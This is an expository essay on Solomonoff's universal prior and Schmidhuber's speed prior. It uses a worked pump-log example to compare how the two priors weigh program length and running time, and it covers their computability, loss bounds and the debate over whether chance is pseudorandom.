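# The Universal Prior, the Speed Prior, and What an Agent Should Expect to Experience Next

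## What does the universal prior say about what comes next?

The universal prior assigns probabilities to sequences of observations before any observations have been made, giving more probability to sequences that short computer programs can produce. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a general method of prediction, and Leonid Levin later made it mathematically rigorous. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), also gives less probability to sequences that need much computing time. The two priors can give different odds for the same future, which raises the question of whether two rational agents who adopt different priors should expect different futures or act differently.

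Suppose a watchman logs a pump every hour, writing 0 if it ran and 1 if it stopped. After four hours the log reads 0000, and the watchman must decide whether to call a mechanic for the fifth hour. Logic alone can't settle whether the pump will stop, because either outcome is consistent with the log. A prior, combined with the log, gives a probability for each outcome. If one prior puts the chance of a stop at 20% and another puts it at 80%, the watchman's decision may depend on which prior is right to use.

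A neutral prior, which gives every possible log the same probability, makes it impossible to learn from the log. Half of all logs that begin 0000 continue with a 0 and half with a 1, and the same holds after four thousand zeros. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that past experience with other prediction problems doesn't help either, because learning which bias works is itself a prediction problem with the same defect. Anyone who predicts better than chance starts with some bias that did not come from the data. The universal prior is a proposal about what that bias should be.

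### Programs and their lengths

Any record of observations can be written as a string of bits, and so can any program. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on tapes of unlimited length. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it. To define the universal prior, we choose one universal machine, called the reference machine, and measure the length of programs on it. The usual choice is a machine that reads its program from left to right and never erases what it has printed.

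The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and halt. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

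Now let the reference machine read random bits, one fair coin toss after another. The chance that the tosses spell out a given program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). The universal prior M(x) is the chance that the output begins with x. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, writes it as a sum:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

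"Minimal" means that no shorter initial piece of p already prints x, which prevents double counting. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so short programs usually contribute most of the total. The formula doesn't include running time, so a program that prints x after a trillion years counts exactly as much as one of the same length that prints x at once.

If x is the record so far and y is a string of observations that could follow it, the probability of y given x is M(xy)/M(x). Since M(x) is the same for every y, the most probable continuation of a given length is the one with the highest M(xy). Schmidhuber illustrates this with an IQ question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The answer 250 fits, because the polynomial n^5 − 5n^4 − 15n^3 + 125n^2 − 224n + 120 gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 250 for n = 1 to 5, but on any ordinary machine the polynomial takes a longer program than "add two".

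Some programs print x and then never print anything more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) describes two ways to handle this. One can rescale the numbers so that they behave like ordinary probabilities, or interpret the shortfall as the chance that the record ends after x.

### The pump, worked by hand

A real universal machine has infinitely many programs, so nobody can do the full sum on paper. We can illustrate the arithmetic with a toy machine, machine A, which has four kinds of program. Machine B is the same except that two of the codes are swapped.

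| Output | Code on A | Code on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 forever | 0 | 110 |
| 1 forever | 10 | 10 |
| four 0s, then 1 forever | 110 | 0 |
| a copy of whatever bits follow the code | 111 | 111 |

On machine A, three minimal programs print a string that begins 0000. The code 0 has one bit and weight 1/2, the code 110 has three bits and weight 1/8, and the copying program 1110000 has seven bits and weight 1/128. So M(0000) = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/128 = 81/128.

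For a fifth zero, the program 110 no longer contributes and the copying program needs one more bit, so M(00000) = 1/2 + 1/256 = 129/256. For a stop in the fifth hour, M(00001) = 1/8 + 1/256 = 33/256. Dividing each by 81/128 gives the watchman a probability of about 80% that the pump runs and 20% that it stops.

The same calculation on machine B reverses the probabilities, giving a 20% chance that the pump runs and an 80% chance that it stops. The pump is the same, but on B "four zeros and then ones" happens to have the shorter code.

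### Dominance

The main argument for M is that no computable prior can predict much better than it in the long run. For every computable prior μ there is a positive constant c such that M(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for every string x, however long. The constant is roughly 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. This property, called dominance, holds because some of the reference machine's programs begin with a description of μ and then use the remaining random bits to draw a string from μ. Those programs alone contribute roughly 2^(−K(μ))·μ(x) to M(x).

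Log loss scores a forecaster by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If a forecaster's whole method fits into 1,000 bits, taking logarithms of the dominance inequality shows that M's total log loss can exceed that forecaster's by at most about 1,000 bits, however long the record runs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that this property, not the preference for simplicity, is what provably makes M a good predictor.

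Hutter gives a similar bound for a sequence that a program can print outright. The probability that M gives to anything other than the true next bit, summed over every step, is at most 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. If that program has 100 bits, the sum stays below 70 over an infinite future.

These bounds limit the total error but not when the errors occur, and an agent who has to decide now cares about the next bit. Hutter's result for single steps is weaker. After n hours without a stop, the probability M assigns to a stop in the next hour is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is below about 1/n, so M soon gives little weight to a stop. Oddly, the probability jumps whenever n has a short description. M assigns a higher probability to a stop at hour 1,048,576, which is 2^20, than at an unremarkable hour nearby. Hutter points out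 that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000, and that the jumps average out when the observer doesn't know exactly when the sequence began.

A short record can still be enough if it contains the right information. In another of Hutter's examples, every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows about a million errors, but a sharper bound, which measures how much description is still missing after the first picture has been observed, allows only a few.

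### The choice of reference machine

Machines A and B disagreed because program length depends on the language. The standard reply is the compiler theorem, which says that for any two universal machines U and V, there is a fixed string of bits, called a compiler, that makes U behave like V when placed before a program for V. If the compiler has c bits, every program for V becomes a program for U that is c bits longer, so U's version of M is at least 2^(−c) times V's version. The same argument works with U and V swapped. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, concludes from this that the choice of machine is not important.

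How reassuring this is depends on c. For the toy machines the factor is only 4, which was enough to reverse the forecast. With a 1,000-bit compiler, which is small for software, two universal priors can differ on a given string by a factor of about 10^301.

More data does help. If the pump runs through the fifth hour, the program for "four zeros and then ones" is ruled out on both machines, and the chance of a stop in the sixth hour falls to 0.4% on A and 1.5% on B. Neth states the general result that any two versions of M almost surely converge on the same predictions as evidence accumulates. Sterkenburg adds that they never converge on some exceptional sequences.

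The disagreement between two fixed universal machines will almost surely fade as the record grows, but for a fixed record, there is no limit to how much two machines can disagree. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that for every finite continuation of a short record, there is a universal machine that predicts it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) makes the same point about error bounds, which a poor enough machine can make arbitrarily large. An agent who has to decide now has a fixed record, so convergence in the limit doesn't help it.

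Rathmanner and Hutter's preferred remedy is to put background knowledge in front of the record. The watchman has seen other pumps and knows some physics. Written out in full, that knowledge makes the string long, and the choice between ordinary machines then matters much less. Ebtekar and colleagues note that this does not rule out a perverse machine, because universal priors can spread their probability in any way at all over strings of a given finite length. They give up the search for absolute simplicity and measure program length relative to all the information the agent already has. For someone who has memorised the play, "Text of Hamlet" is a complete program for *Hamlet*. A rival can then do better only to the extent that it has information about the data built into it. This position seems the most defensible, though it makes the prior relative to the agent. A fair comparison between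 M and another prior therefore has to use the same reference machine for both, or the difference might come from the machine alone.

### Why nobody can compute M

A program can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever a new minimal program of length ℓ prints x. But this procedure can't determine how far the estimate is below M(x), because a short program that has printed nothing so far might still print x or might run forever without printing anything, and no general method can determine which.

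Predictions are harder to approximate, because the probability of a continuation is a ratio of two such estimates, and the ratio can rise or fall as both estimates increase. Sterkenburg shows that the predictions are computable only in the limit, meaning that some procedure converges to the right value but there is no way to tell at any stage how close it is.

A better definition would not get around this. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by writing down, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never does better than guessing on this sequence and so fails to learn it.

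So in practice an agent has to use a computable substitute, and Hutter lists the speed prior among the candidates. Neth argues that the convergence theorem for versions of M doesn't apply to these substitutes, because each computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different priors can do this to different sequences. Two computable approximations to M may disagree forever, and more shared evidence can drive them further apart. Someone who defends M on the ground that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence accumulates cannot assume the same of whatever they actually compute.

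### When a difference in odds changes a choice

Suppose the mechanic costs 30, and a stop costs 100 if no mechanic is on site but nothing beyond the fee if one is. Machine A gives a 20% chance of a stop, so leaving the pump alone has an expected cost of about 20, which is less than the mechanic's fee. Under machine B's 80%, the expected cost rises to about 80, and the watchman should call.

Hutter gives the general rule for two options. Let a be what a needless call wastes (here 30) and b what a call saves if the pump stops (here 70). Calling is better when the chance of a stop is above a/(a + b), here 30%. The probabilities from A and B are on opposite sides of that threshold.

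A difference between two priors is decision-relevant when it changes which option has the highest expected value. If the mechanic cost 10, the threshold would be 10% and the watchman should call the mechanic under either machine's forecast, while at a cost of 90 he should call under neither. The forecasts differ as much as before, but the difference doesn't change what he should do at either price. It also doesn't matter at the original price once the fifth hour has passed quietly, because 0.4% and 1.5% are both far below the 30% threshold.

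Even a small difference between priors can change a decision. If a stop would flood a town at a cost of a million, the threshold for making a call that costs 30 drops to a 0.003% chance of a stop. An agent whose prior puts that chance at 0.01% should call, while one whose prior puts it at 0.001% should not, though a stop is very unlikely under both priors. Whether a difference between priors changes the decision depends as much on the stakes and the options as on the priors themselves.

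### Where the question arose

Schmidhuber's 1997 paper applied Solomonoff's general theory of sequence prediction to the history of the whole universe. He imagined a Great Programmer who runs every computable universe on one big computer, giving the first program every second step, the next program every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. The program that does this is very short, whereas a program for one arbitrarily chosen universe is usually very long, so computing all universes usually takes less information than computing just one. Schmidhuber then asked how likely it is that a short program runs our universe, and took the universal prior as the natural way to answer. His version differs slightly from M because it uses three symbols and counts only programs that halt. The Great Programmer "does not worry about computation time", and the inhabitants of a universe cannot tell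 how many steps the computer takes to produce each of their moments.

In *ANNOUNCE*, a message of 15 January 1998, Wei Dai invited readers to join a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist, which became known as the "everything" list. Dai suggested three papers as a basis for discussion, including Schmidhuber's, and proposed questions such as what a reasonable prior would be for the universe one is in and how one should predict the future. These questions concern an observer inside a universe, which adds a difficulty that is easy to miss in the pump log example. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that a program that predicts what somebody sees must describe where that observer is as well as the world around them.

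Schmidhuber's 1997 paper left out computation time, but by 2000 he had changed his mind. He credits his brother Christof, a physicist who was dissatisfied with the omission. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, parts of which began as replies to messages on Dai's list, describes a range of priors, from one based on the shortest description to one based on the fastest computation. The Great Programmer now has limited resources, and Schmidhuber calls the prior based on the fastest computation arguably the most plausible of them all.

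## How does the speed prior weigh computing time?

M does not depend on how long programs run, so part of a string's probability can come from programs that run past any computable time limit. Schmidhuber thinks a prior should give no weight to such computations.

His other argument assumes that the Great Programmer who computes our universe has limited computing resources, and perhaps produces our universe only as a by-product of a search for something else. Such a programmer would use the fastest method of running all universes, and would be less likely to carry out a calculation the more steps it takes. The inhabitants don't know how far the calculation will go, but they should think it unlikely to reach universes that take very many steps to compute.

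Schmidhuber turns this into a postulate about all the strings that the fastest method of computing everything cannot produce within time t. Their total prior probability should be inversely proportional to t. Strings that need more than a million steps then share about a millionth of the probability, and those that need more than a billion share about a billionth.

The argument supports some penalty on computing time, but it doesn't single out 1/t. A penalty of 1/t² would also make long calculations less probable. Someone who uses M only as a method of prediction, with no view about who or what computes the universe, has no reason to accept the premise about limits on computing resources.

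### FAST, phase by phase

The postulate refers to the fastest method of computing everything. The Great Programmer's method of 1997 gave each program on the list half as much time as the one before it, so the hundredth program ran 2^100 times slower than it would have run alone.

FAST, an algorithm that Schmidhuber adapted from a search method of Levin's, divides the time more evenly. It works in phases. In phase i, it takes every program of length ℓ up to i and runs it from the beginning for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. In the first four phases, a single program gets this many steps:

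| Length of program | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 bits | – | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 bits | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| 4 bits | – | – | – | 1 |

Each extra bit halves the time a program gets. If we count every string of bits as a program, each extra bit also doubles the number of programs of that length, so every length gets the same total time. Phase i then takes i·2^i steps, and each later phase takes a little more than twice as many steps as the one before. Restarting the programs in each phase wastes little time, because all the earlier phases together take fewer steps than the current one.

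If a program of length ℓ needs t steps to print x, it first gets enough time in phase ℓ + log₂ t, rounded up. For example, a 10-bit program that needs 64 steps prints x in phase 16 and in every later phase. The smallest value of ℓ + log₂ t over all programs that print x is the Levin complexity of x, written Kt(x).

FAST slows each program down by a constant factor, which is roughly two thousand for a 10-bit program. The 1997 method would slow the same program by a factor of more than 2^1000, because a 10-bit program is more than a thousand places down the list. No other way of running all programs together can run them faster than FAST by more than a constant factor.

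### From FAST to the speed prior

Since each phase costs about twice as much as the one before, the postulate suggests giving it half the probability. Phase i gets probability 2^(−i), and within the phase each program has its usual weight of 2^(−ℓ):

S(x) = the sum over i = 1, 2, 3, … of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x in phase i)

We can also describe S as a procedure for drawing a random string, which Schmidhuber calls GUESS. GUESS tosses a coin until heads comes up and, if that takes i tosses, sets a limit of 2^i steps. It then runs the reference machine on random bits and halves the limit whenever the machine reads another bit, which splits the time evenly between the bit's two possible values. Ebtekar and colleagues split time the same way in a procedure that approximates M from below, but there the total time grows without bound.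 GUESS penalizes slow programs because it draws the initial limit at random. This initial limit is usually small, but its average is infinite, because a limit of 2^i has probability 2^(−i) and so every i adds 1 to the average.

Schmidhuber had already used a nearly identical search on toy learning problems. From a few training examples, it found neural network weights that did extremely well on a much larger test set. Success on toy problems is weak evidence that the prior suits the world at large.

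A program of length ℓ that prints x in t steps has a weight of about 2^(−2ℓ)/t. It first prints x in phase i, where i is about ℓ + log₂ t. In that phase it contributes 2^(−i) × 2^(−ℓ), which is about 2^(−ℓ)/t × 2^(−ℓ), or 2^(−2ℓ)/t. Its contribution halves in each later phase, so the later phases together only double the total. The exact weight is always between one and two times 2^(−2ℓ)/t. For the 10-bit program that needs 64 steps, the estimate is 2^(−26) and the exact weight is 2^(−25).

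Length counts twice in this formula. A longer program is less likely to come up when we toss coins for its bits, and it also gets a smaller share of each phase, so it finishes in a later, less probable phase. An extra bit therefore divides a program's weight by 4, while doubling the running time divides it by 2. Wei Dai objected to the factor of 4.

### What happens as the record grows

Suppose a program prints x, the first n bits of a sequence, within f(n) steps for every n, and suppose g(n) grows faster than f(n). By Theorem 6.1 of *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the combined share of S(x) from all programs that need at least g(n) steps to print x approaches zero as n grows.

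The rule of thumb shows why. The weights 2^(−ℓ) of the slow programs add up to at most 1, however many there are, so after we divide by their running times, they contribute at most about 1/g(n) together. The fast program alone contributes at least 2^(−2ℓ)/f(n). The ratio of the slow programs' contribution to the fast program's is therefore at most about 2^(2ℓ) × f(n)/g(n), which goes to zero because g grows faster than f.

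FAST is one of the fastest programs for any such sequence, up to a constant factor. It produces a record x in about 2^(Kt(x)) steps. Schmidhuber deduces that, as the record grows, the continuation will with probability 1 be computable within a constant multiple of that time. He recommends predicting the continuation y that minimizes Kt(xy).

How much this matters to an agent depends on the length of its record. If a 20-bit program needs n steps to produce an n-bit record, and the programs it is compared with need n² steps, the bound on the ratio is about 2^40/n, which doesn't fall below 1 until the record is about a trillion bits long. The theorem also covers only differences in growth rate. If one program always takes ten times as long as another of the same length, it keeps a tenth of the other's weight however long the record gets.

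### A second speed prior

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant that counts length only once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. An extra bit now halves a program's weight, as it does under M, and doubling the running time also halves it. In terms of FAST, S_Kt counts every program that prints x in a given phase equally, while S weights each one by 2^(−ℓ).

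S_Kt satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate, where t is the running time of the individual program. If no program prints a string within t steps, S_Kt divides the weight 2^(−ℓ) of every program for that string by more than t. Since the weights before division add up to at most 1, all such strings have a total probability of at most 1/t. The equivalent of Theorem 6.1 also holds for S_Kt, and Filan and colleagues know of no priors other than S and S_Kt with both properties.

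We can compare the priors on the watchman's log of 0000, using machine A from the previous section. Suppose first that every program takes five steps to print five bits. Then suppose that "four zeros and then ones" takes 1,000 steps, because it has to work something out before it prints the first 1. With the rule of thumb for S, and with the two outcomes rescaled to add up to 100%, the chance of a stop in the fifth hour is:

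| Prior | All programs take 5 steps | The stopping program takes 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| M | 20% | 20% |
| S_Kt | 20% | 0.9% |
| S | 5.9% | 0.04% |

S differs from M even when all the running times are equal, because it penalises program length more heavily. If the mechanic costs 10, so that the threshold for calling is 10%, the watchman in the first column should call the mechanic under M and S_Kt but not under S. In the second column he should call only under M. Most of the 0.9% probability that S_Kt gives to a stop comes from the copying program, which is long but quick.

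### What the speed priors can predict

The main argument for M is its dominance, and S_Kt has a weaker form of this property. The weaker form covers distributions that are estimable in polynomial time, meaning that some algorithm can produce numbers that never fall below a fixed fraction of the true probabilities, in time at most polynomial in the length of the record. For such a distribution μ, S_Kt(x) is at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in the length of x, whereas M(x) is at least μ(x) divided by a constant. The polynomial comes from the time a program needs to calculate the probabilities and print x.

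Filan and colleagues use this to bound the number of errors. Let L be the expected number of errors that a forecaster who knows the true distribution makes in n steps. A forecaster who uses S_Kt makes at most 2D + 2√(LD) more, where D grows no faster than log n. The same formula holds for M, except that D stays below a constant. If the sequence has no randomness, L is zero and the forecaster using S_Kt makes about log n errors. If the sequence is random, the excess is at most of the order of √(n log n), so the excess per step goes to zero. The bounds contain constants that depend on the distribution and may be large.

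For Schmidhuber's S, the same proof works only for sequences without randomness. Because S counts length twice, S(x) is at least μ(x)² divided by a polynomial, whereas the bound for S_Kt uses μ(x). When μ gives the sequence probability 1, squaring changes nothing, and S makes about log n errors, just like S_Kt. For fair coin tosses, μ(x) is 2^(−n) and its square is 2^(−2n), so D can grow in proportion to n and the bound becomes useless. This leaves open whether S predicts coin tosses badly. Filan and colleagues suspect that S does not satisfy the bound for random sequences, but they don't prove it.

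### How hard it is to compute them

Unlike M, both speed priors can be computed to any accuracy, because we can run FAST for k phases and then bound what the remaining phases could add. For S, the remaining phases have a total probability of 2^(−k), so about 2n phases are enough for a record of n bits. For S_Kt, the bound shrinks only like 2/(k + 1), because long programs that run quickly keep more of their weight. S_Kt therefore needs on the order of 2^n phases, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of phases. Ignoring smaller factors, a ten-bit record takes about 40 million steps under S and more than 2^1000 under S_Kt. The milder penalty on length gives S_Kt better guarantees but requires far more computation.

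No polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate either version of the speed prior for every record. Filan and colleagues prove this with a construction like Putnam's. If such an algorithm existed, one could use it to build a sequence, computable in polynomial time, on which a forecaster using the prior would be wrong at every step. This would contradict the loss bounds, which allow only about log n errors in n steps.

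The calculation is easier when the record itself comes from a polynomial-time program, because that program guarantees the record a fairly high probability and FAST needs fewer phases. The results of Filan and colleagues, with M for comparison, are:

| | M | S | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program with ℓ bits and t steps | 2^(−ℓ) | about 2^(−2ℓ)/t | 2^(−ℓ)/t |
| What it provably predicts | any computable distribution | non-random sequences computable in polynomial time | any distribution estimable in polynomial time |
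| Time to compute | not computable | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time when the record comes from a polynomial-time program | – | polynomial | exponential |

They leave open whether better loss bounds exist and how fast the best algorithms for computing S and S_Kt could be. They also suggest a more general prior that would mix probability distributions directly and discount each one by its computing time. Nobody had worked out how hard that mixture would be to compute.

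The choice of reference machine is another difficulty. When one machine imitates another, the imitation takes extra time as well as the compiler's extra bits. Schmidhuber holds that changing the machine makes no essential difference to S, which is right if the slowdown is a constant factor. Filan and colleagues assume only that the slowdown is polynomial, so a program that takes n steps on one machine might take n² on another, and the two machines' versions of S_Kt can then differ more and more as the record grows. *From SLT to AIT* contains a more encouraging result for another computable form of Solomonoff's method, which is somewhat independent of the choice of machine, although it satisfies a weaker error bound than M.

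### Records that never end

Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so S gives the first n bits of any sequence a probability of at most about 1/n and every infinite sequence a probability of zero. M has no such limit. On machine A, M gives the endless sequence of zeros a probability of 1/2.

S can still predict a process that never stops, because a prediction only compares continuations of the same length. Suppose "0 forever" prints one bit per step and the log contains n zeros. Adding another zero multiplies that program's weight by about n/(n + 1). A fast program that prints n zeros and then a 1 loses about the same fraction, so the odds between 0 and 1 hardly change. The fraction lost at each step is about 1/(n + 1), which adds up over n steps to roughly the natural logarithm of n. For this sequence, that sum accounts for the logarithm in the loss bound.

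As with M, one can either rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1 or treat the missing weight as the chance that the record ends. The choice matters much more for S. If the missing weight is the chance of an end, then after a million hours of zeros, the record has about a one in a million chance of ending in the next hour, but only about an even chance of ever reaching two million hours. An agent who rescales at every step doesn't expect the record to end at all. Schmidhuber treats the missing weight as the chance of an end. On his reading, the history of our universe has at most an even chance of continuing into the next phase of FAST, and he uses this to predict how long the universe will last.

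### Fixed time limits

Recent work has mostly replaced the gradual penalty with a fixed time limit. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) starts from the probability that a universal machine prints x when it gets t random bits and t steps. Programs that exceed the limit contribute nothing to this probability, and running time doesn't affect the weight of the rest. S is roughly a mixture of such priors, in which the weight halves each time the limit doubles.

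We can easily draw a string from a time-limited prior by running a random program, but prediction is harder because the string must begin with the record so far. If we draw until one fits, a 20-bit record may take about a million tries and a 1,000-bit record about 2^1000. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains how to avoid this by splitting the record. The predictor gives the older part to the random program as extra input, so only the short recent part has to match.

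With this method, Hirahara and Nanashima prove that a single algorithm can predict, in time polynomial in t, almost every symbol of any sequence that an unknown program generates in t steps. The proof assumes that some fast algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. That assumption is probably false, because it would rule out one-way functions, the easy-to-compute but hard-to-reverse functions that modern cryptography depends on.

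Hirahara and Nanashima also have a result that needs no assumption. They construct a list of polynomial-time predictors that differ only in running time and target accuracy. If any polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit of a given source well, some predictor on the list can too. They warn that these predictors may be too slow for practical use.

Even under the helpful assumption, the general algorithm needs very many observations. Suppose we allow an error of 0.1 in each predicted distribution and failure at a tenth of the positions. For a source with an s-bit program and n-bit symbols, the proven requirement is about 10^11 × n² × s symbols, apart from constants and logarithms. Goldberg and colleagues pose as an open problem whether about 1,000 × s would be enough.

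Some kinds of learning don't require matching the record. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) consider a learner who sees a series of data points from an unknown polynomial-time process and has to predict a label for each one. Because the learner doesn't have to predict the data points, random draws from a time-limited universal distribution are enough, even if none of them begins with the record. If the true labelling rule belongs to a class that is not too rich, the error per prediction goes to zero. Predicting the process itself from the same distribution would still be hard if one-way functions exist.

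Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, use the original S to ask whether someone who has searched for short descriptions of some data should expect to find a still shorter one by searching longer. They measure time on a scale that uses the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run and grows faster than any computable function. Under M, the chance of further progress falls exponentially with the time since the last success, measured on this scale. Under S, the chance is approximately zero from the start, because descriptions that take that long to run have almost no weight. They note that this is partly an artefact of their time scale. With realistic running times, S would leave more room for further progress.

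## On which futures do the two priors disagree, and can evidence settle it?

M and the speed priors make nearly the same predictions for data that a short, fast program produces. Suppose a 50-bit program prints one bit per step. By Hutter's bound, the probabilities that M gives to wrong bits add up to at most 0.69 × 50, or about 35, however long the record runs. For the speed priors, the limit also depends on the running time. An argument that Filan and colleagues use for S limits the sum after t steps to 0.69 × (50 + log₂ t) under S_Kt and 0.69 × (100 + log₂ t) under S. After a million bits, these limits are about 48 and 83.

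So M gives the wrong bit more than a 10% chance at no more than about 350 of the million positions, and S does so at no more than about 830. At all other positions, more than 99.8% of the record, both priors give the true bit a probability of at least 90%.

M and S_Kt can also both learn many random sources. Hutter shows that the number of times M's forecast differs from the true probability by more than a fixed amount is at most proportional to the complexity of the source. S_Kt learns a random source if a fast algorithm can estimate its probabilities. A large disagreement requires a slow program or, for S, a random source.

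### Two programs with the same past

Suppose only two programs that fit the record are short enough to matter. Program A is 100 bits long and needs 2^50 steps (about 10^15) to print the record and the next observation. Program B is 120 bits long and needs 2^20 steps (about a million). After the record, A prints a 0 and B prints a 1.

M does not depend on the running times. It gives A a weight of 2^(−100) and B a weight of 2^(−120), so it favours A by 2^20, about a million to one. Under S_Kt, the weights are 2^(−150) and 2^(−140), which favours B by 2^10, about a thousand to one. Under S, they are about 2^(−250) and 2^(−260), so S, like M, favours A, by about a thousand to one. The two versions of the speed prior therefore make opposite predictions here.

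The reason is that they set different exchange rates between length and time. Under S_Kt, an extra bit of program costs as much as a doubling of the running time, while under S it costs as much as a quadrupling. B's 20 extra bits are worth a factor of 2^20 in time under S_Kt and 2^40 under S, and A is slower by a factor of 2^30, which lies between the two. If we change only A's running time, the odds are:

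| Steps A needs | M | S_Kt | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^30 | A by 2^20 | A by 2^10 | A by 2^30 |
| 2^50 | A by 2^20 | B by 2^10 | A by 2^10 |
| 2^70 | A by 2^20 | B by 2^30 | B by 2^10 |

No past observation can help the agent choose between A and B. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they give it different probabilities, and both programs give every bit of the record a probability of 1. The next observation will rule out one of the programs, but the agent may have to act before then.

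Even then, the observation is only weak evidence about which prior to use. If a 1 appears, M has a log loss of 20 bits, S has a loss of 10, and S_Kt has almost none. If a 0 appears, S_Kt has a loss of 10 bits and the other two have almost none. An agent that had seen many such forks could compare how well each prior predicted them, but would still have to assume that the next fork resembles the earlier ones.

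Forks like this are easy to construct. One proof by Filan and colleagues uses a program that runs another program until it has printed n bits, stops it, and then prints a chosen bit. Apart from the original program, this needs only some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits. So for every program that still has a long calculation to do, there is a slightly longer program that prints the same past and skips the calculation.

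If the additions come to 30 bits, S_Kt favours the shortcut once the calculation ahead would multiply the total running time by more than 2^30, and S favours the shortcut once that factor exceeds 2^60. M favours the full calculation however long it takes.

### Is apparent chance pseudorandom?

The other disagreement is about randomness. A sequence is pseudorandom if it looks random but a short deterministic program generates it. In *on formally describable universes and measures*, the message announcing his paper to Dai's list, Schmidhuber (2000) predicted that whatever seems random is really the output of a short and fast algorithm.

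Schmidhuber applies this to physics in the paper. Most physicists think the exact moment when a neutron decays is random. If our universe is drawn from S, a simple and fast generator should determine that moment, and the decays of widely separated neutrons should follow a common pattern. The same should hold for measurements on entangled particles. He adds that the generator may not be trivial, since one that is too simple might not allow observers like us to evolve.

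On 17 December 2000, Schmidhuber received an objection to the Speed Prior, S. Other priors give a random string of n bits a probability of about 2^(−n), because its shortest program is essentially a copy of the string. S gives it about 2^(−2n), because S counts length twice. The objector thought it made some sense to favour strings that are fast to compute, but saw no reason to make random strings so much less likely than they need to be.

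In his first reply in the thread (*Re*, 2000), Schmidhuber answered that the other priors also give a vanishing probability to truly random universes. Those priors allow generators so slow that nobody could detect the pattern, and S adds only the assumption that the generator is fast.

Dai (2000), in *Re*, replied that this confuses the probability of one random universe with the probability of all of them together. Each has a very small probability, but there are so many that their number cancels this out. Dai compared two ways of starting a program, X and Y. X contains the laws of our universe and takes any chance events from the random bits that follow. Y contains the same laws but treats the bits that follow as a generator, whose output decides the chance events. X is probably a little shorter than Y.

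Suppose, for example, that X has 500 bits, Y has 510, and the history includes 1,000 chance events with two outcomes each. The programs that begin with X have a total weight of 2^(−500) under M, and those that begin with Y have at most 2^(−510). So M gives true chance odds of at least a thousand to one.

There are 2^1000 programs that begin with X, one for each sequence of outcomes, and each is 1,500 bits long. Ignoring running time, S gives each a weight of 2^(−3000), for a total of 2^(−2000). Placing a 100-bit generator after Y gives a 610-bit program with a weight of 2^(−1220). The generator program therefore has at least 2^780 times the combined weight of the programs that begin with X, and no realistic difference in running time would reverse that.

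These are the odds before anyone has looked for a generator. If someone found a 100-bit generator that reproduced all 1,000 observed outcomes, M would favour it too, by 2^890 to one. The priors differ in how probable they make it that such a generator exists.

Dai thought S's prediction absurd, and his example was a tea leaf. If a short program determines everything that looks like chance, the details of one leaf contain enough information, in theory, to identify that program and compute the whole history of the universe. This is strange but not contradictory, and Schmidhuber accepts something close to it. He argues that physicists should search for the program because finding it would be revolutionary.

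Dai is right about the totals, and Schmidhuber's paper makes the same point. It shows that under one of the broader priors it considers, the combined probability of the most complex histories does not vanish, even though each one without a finite description has probability zero. The conclusion that chance is pseudorandom therefore depends on the double penalty on length, not just on the general preference for short programs.

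### Does S_Kt avoid the objection?

As a remedy, Dai proposed that each new bit of information should reduce a program's weight by a factor of 2 instead of 4, and S_Kt has this property. Under S_Kt, the 2^1000 programs that begin with X each have a weight of 2^(−1500) divided by the running time, so their total weight is 2^(−500) divided by the running time. The programs that begin with Y have a total weight of at most 2^(−510) divided by their own running time. True chance therefore keeps about a thousand times more weight than the pseudorandom generators, unless the generators are about a thousand times faster. Computing a pseudorandom bit normally takes more steps than reading a random one, so dividing by running time should also favor X.

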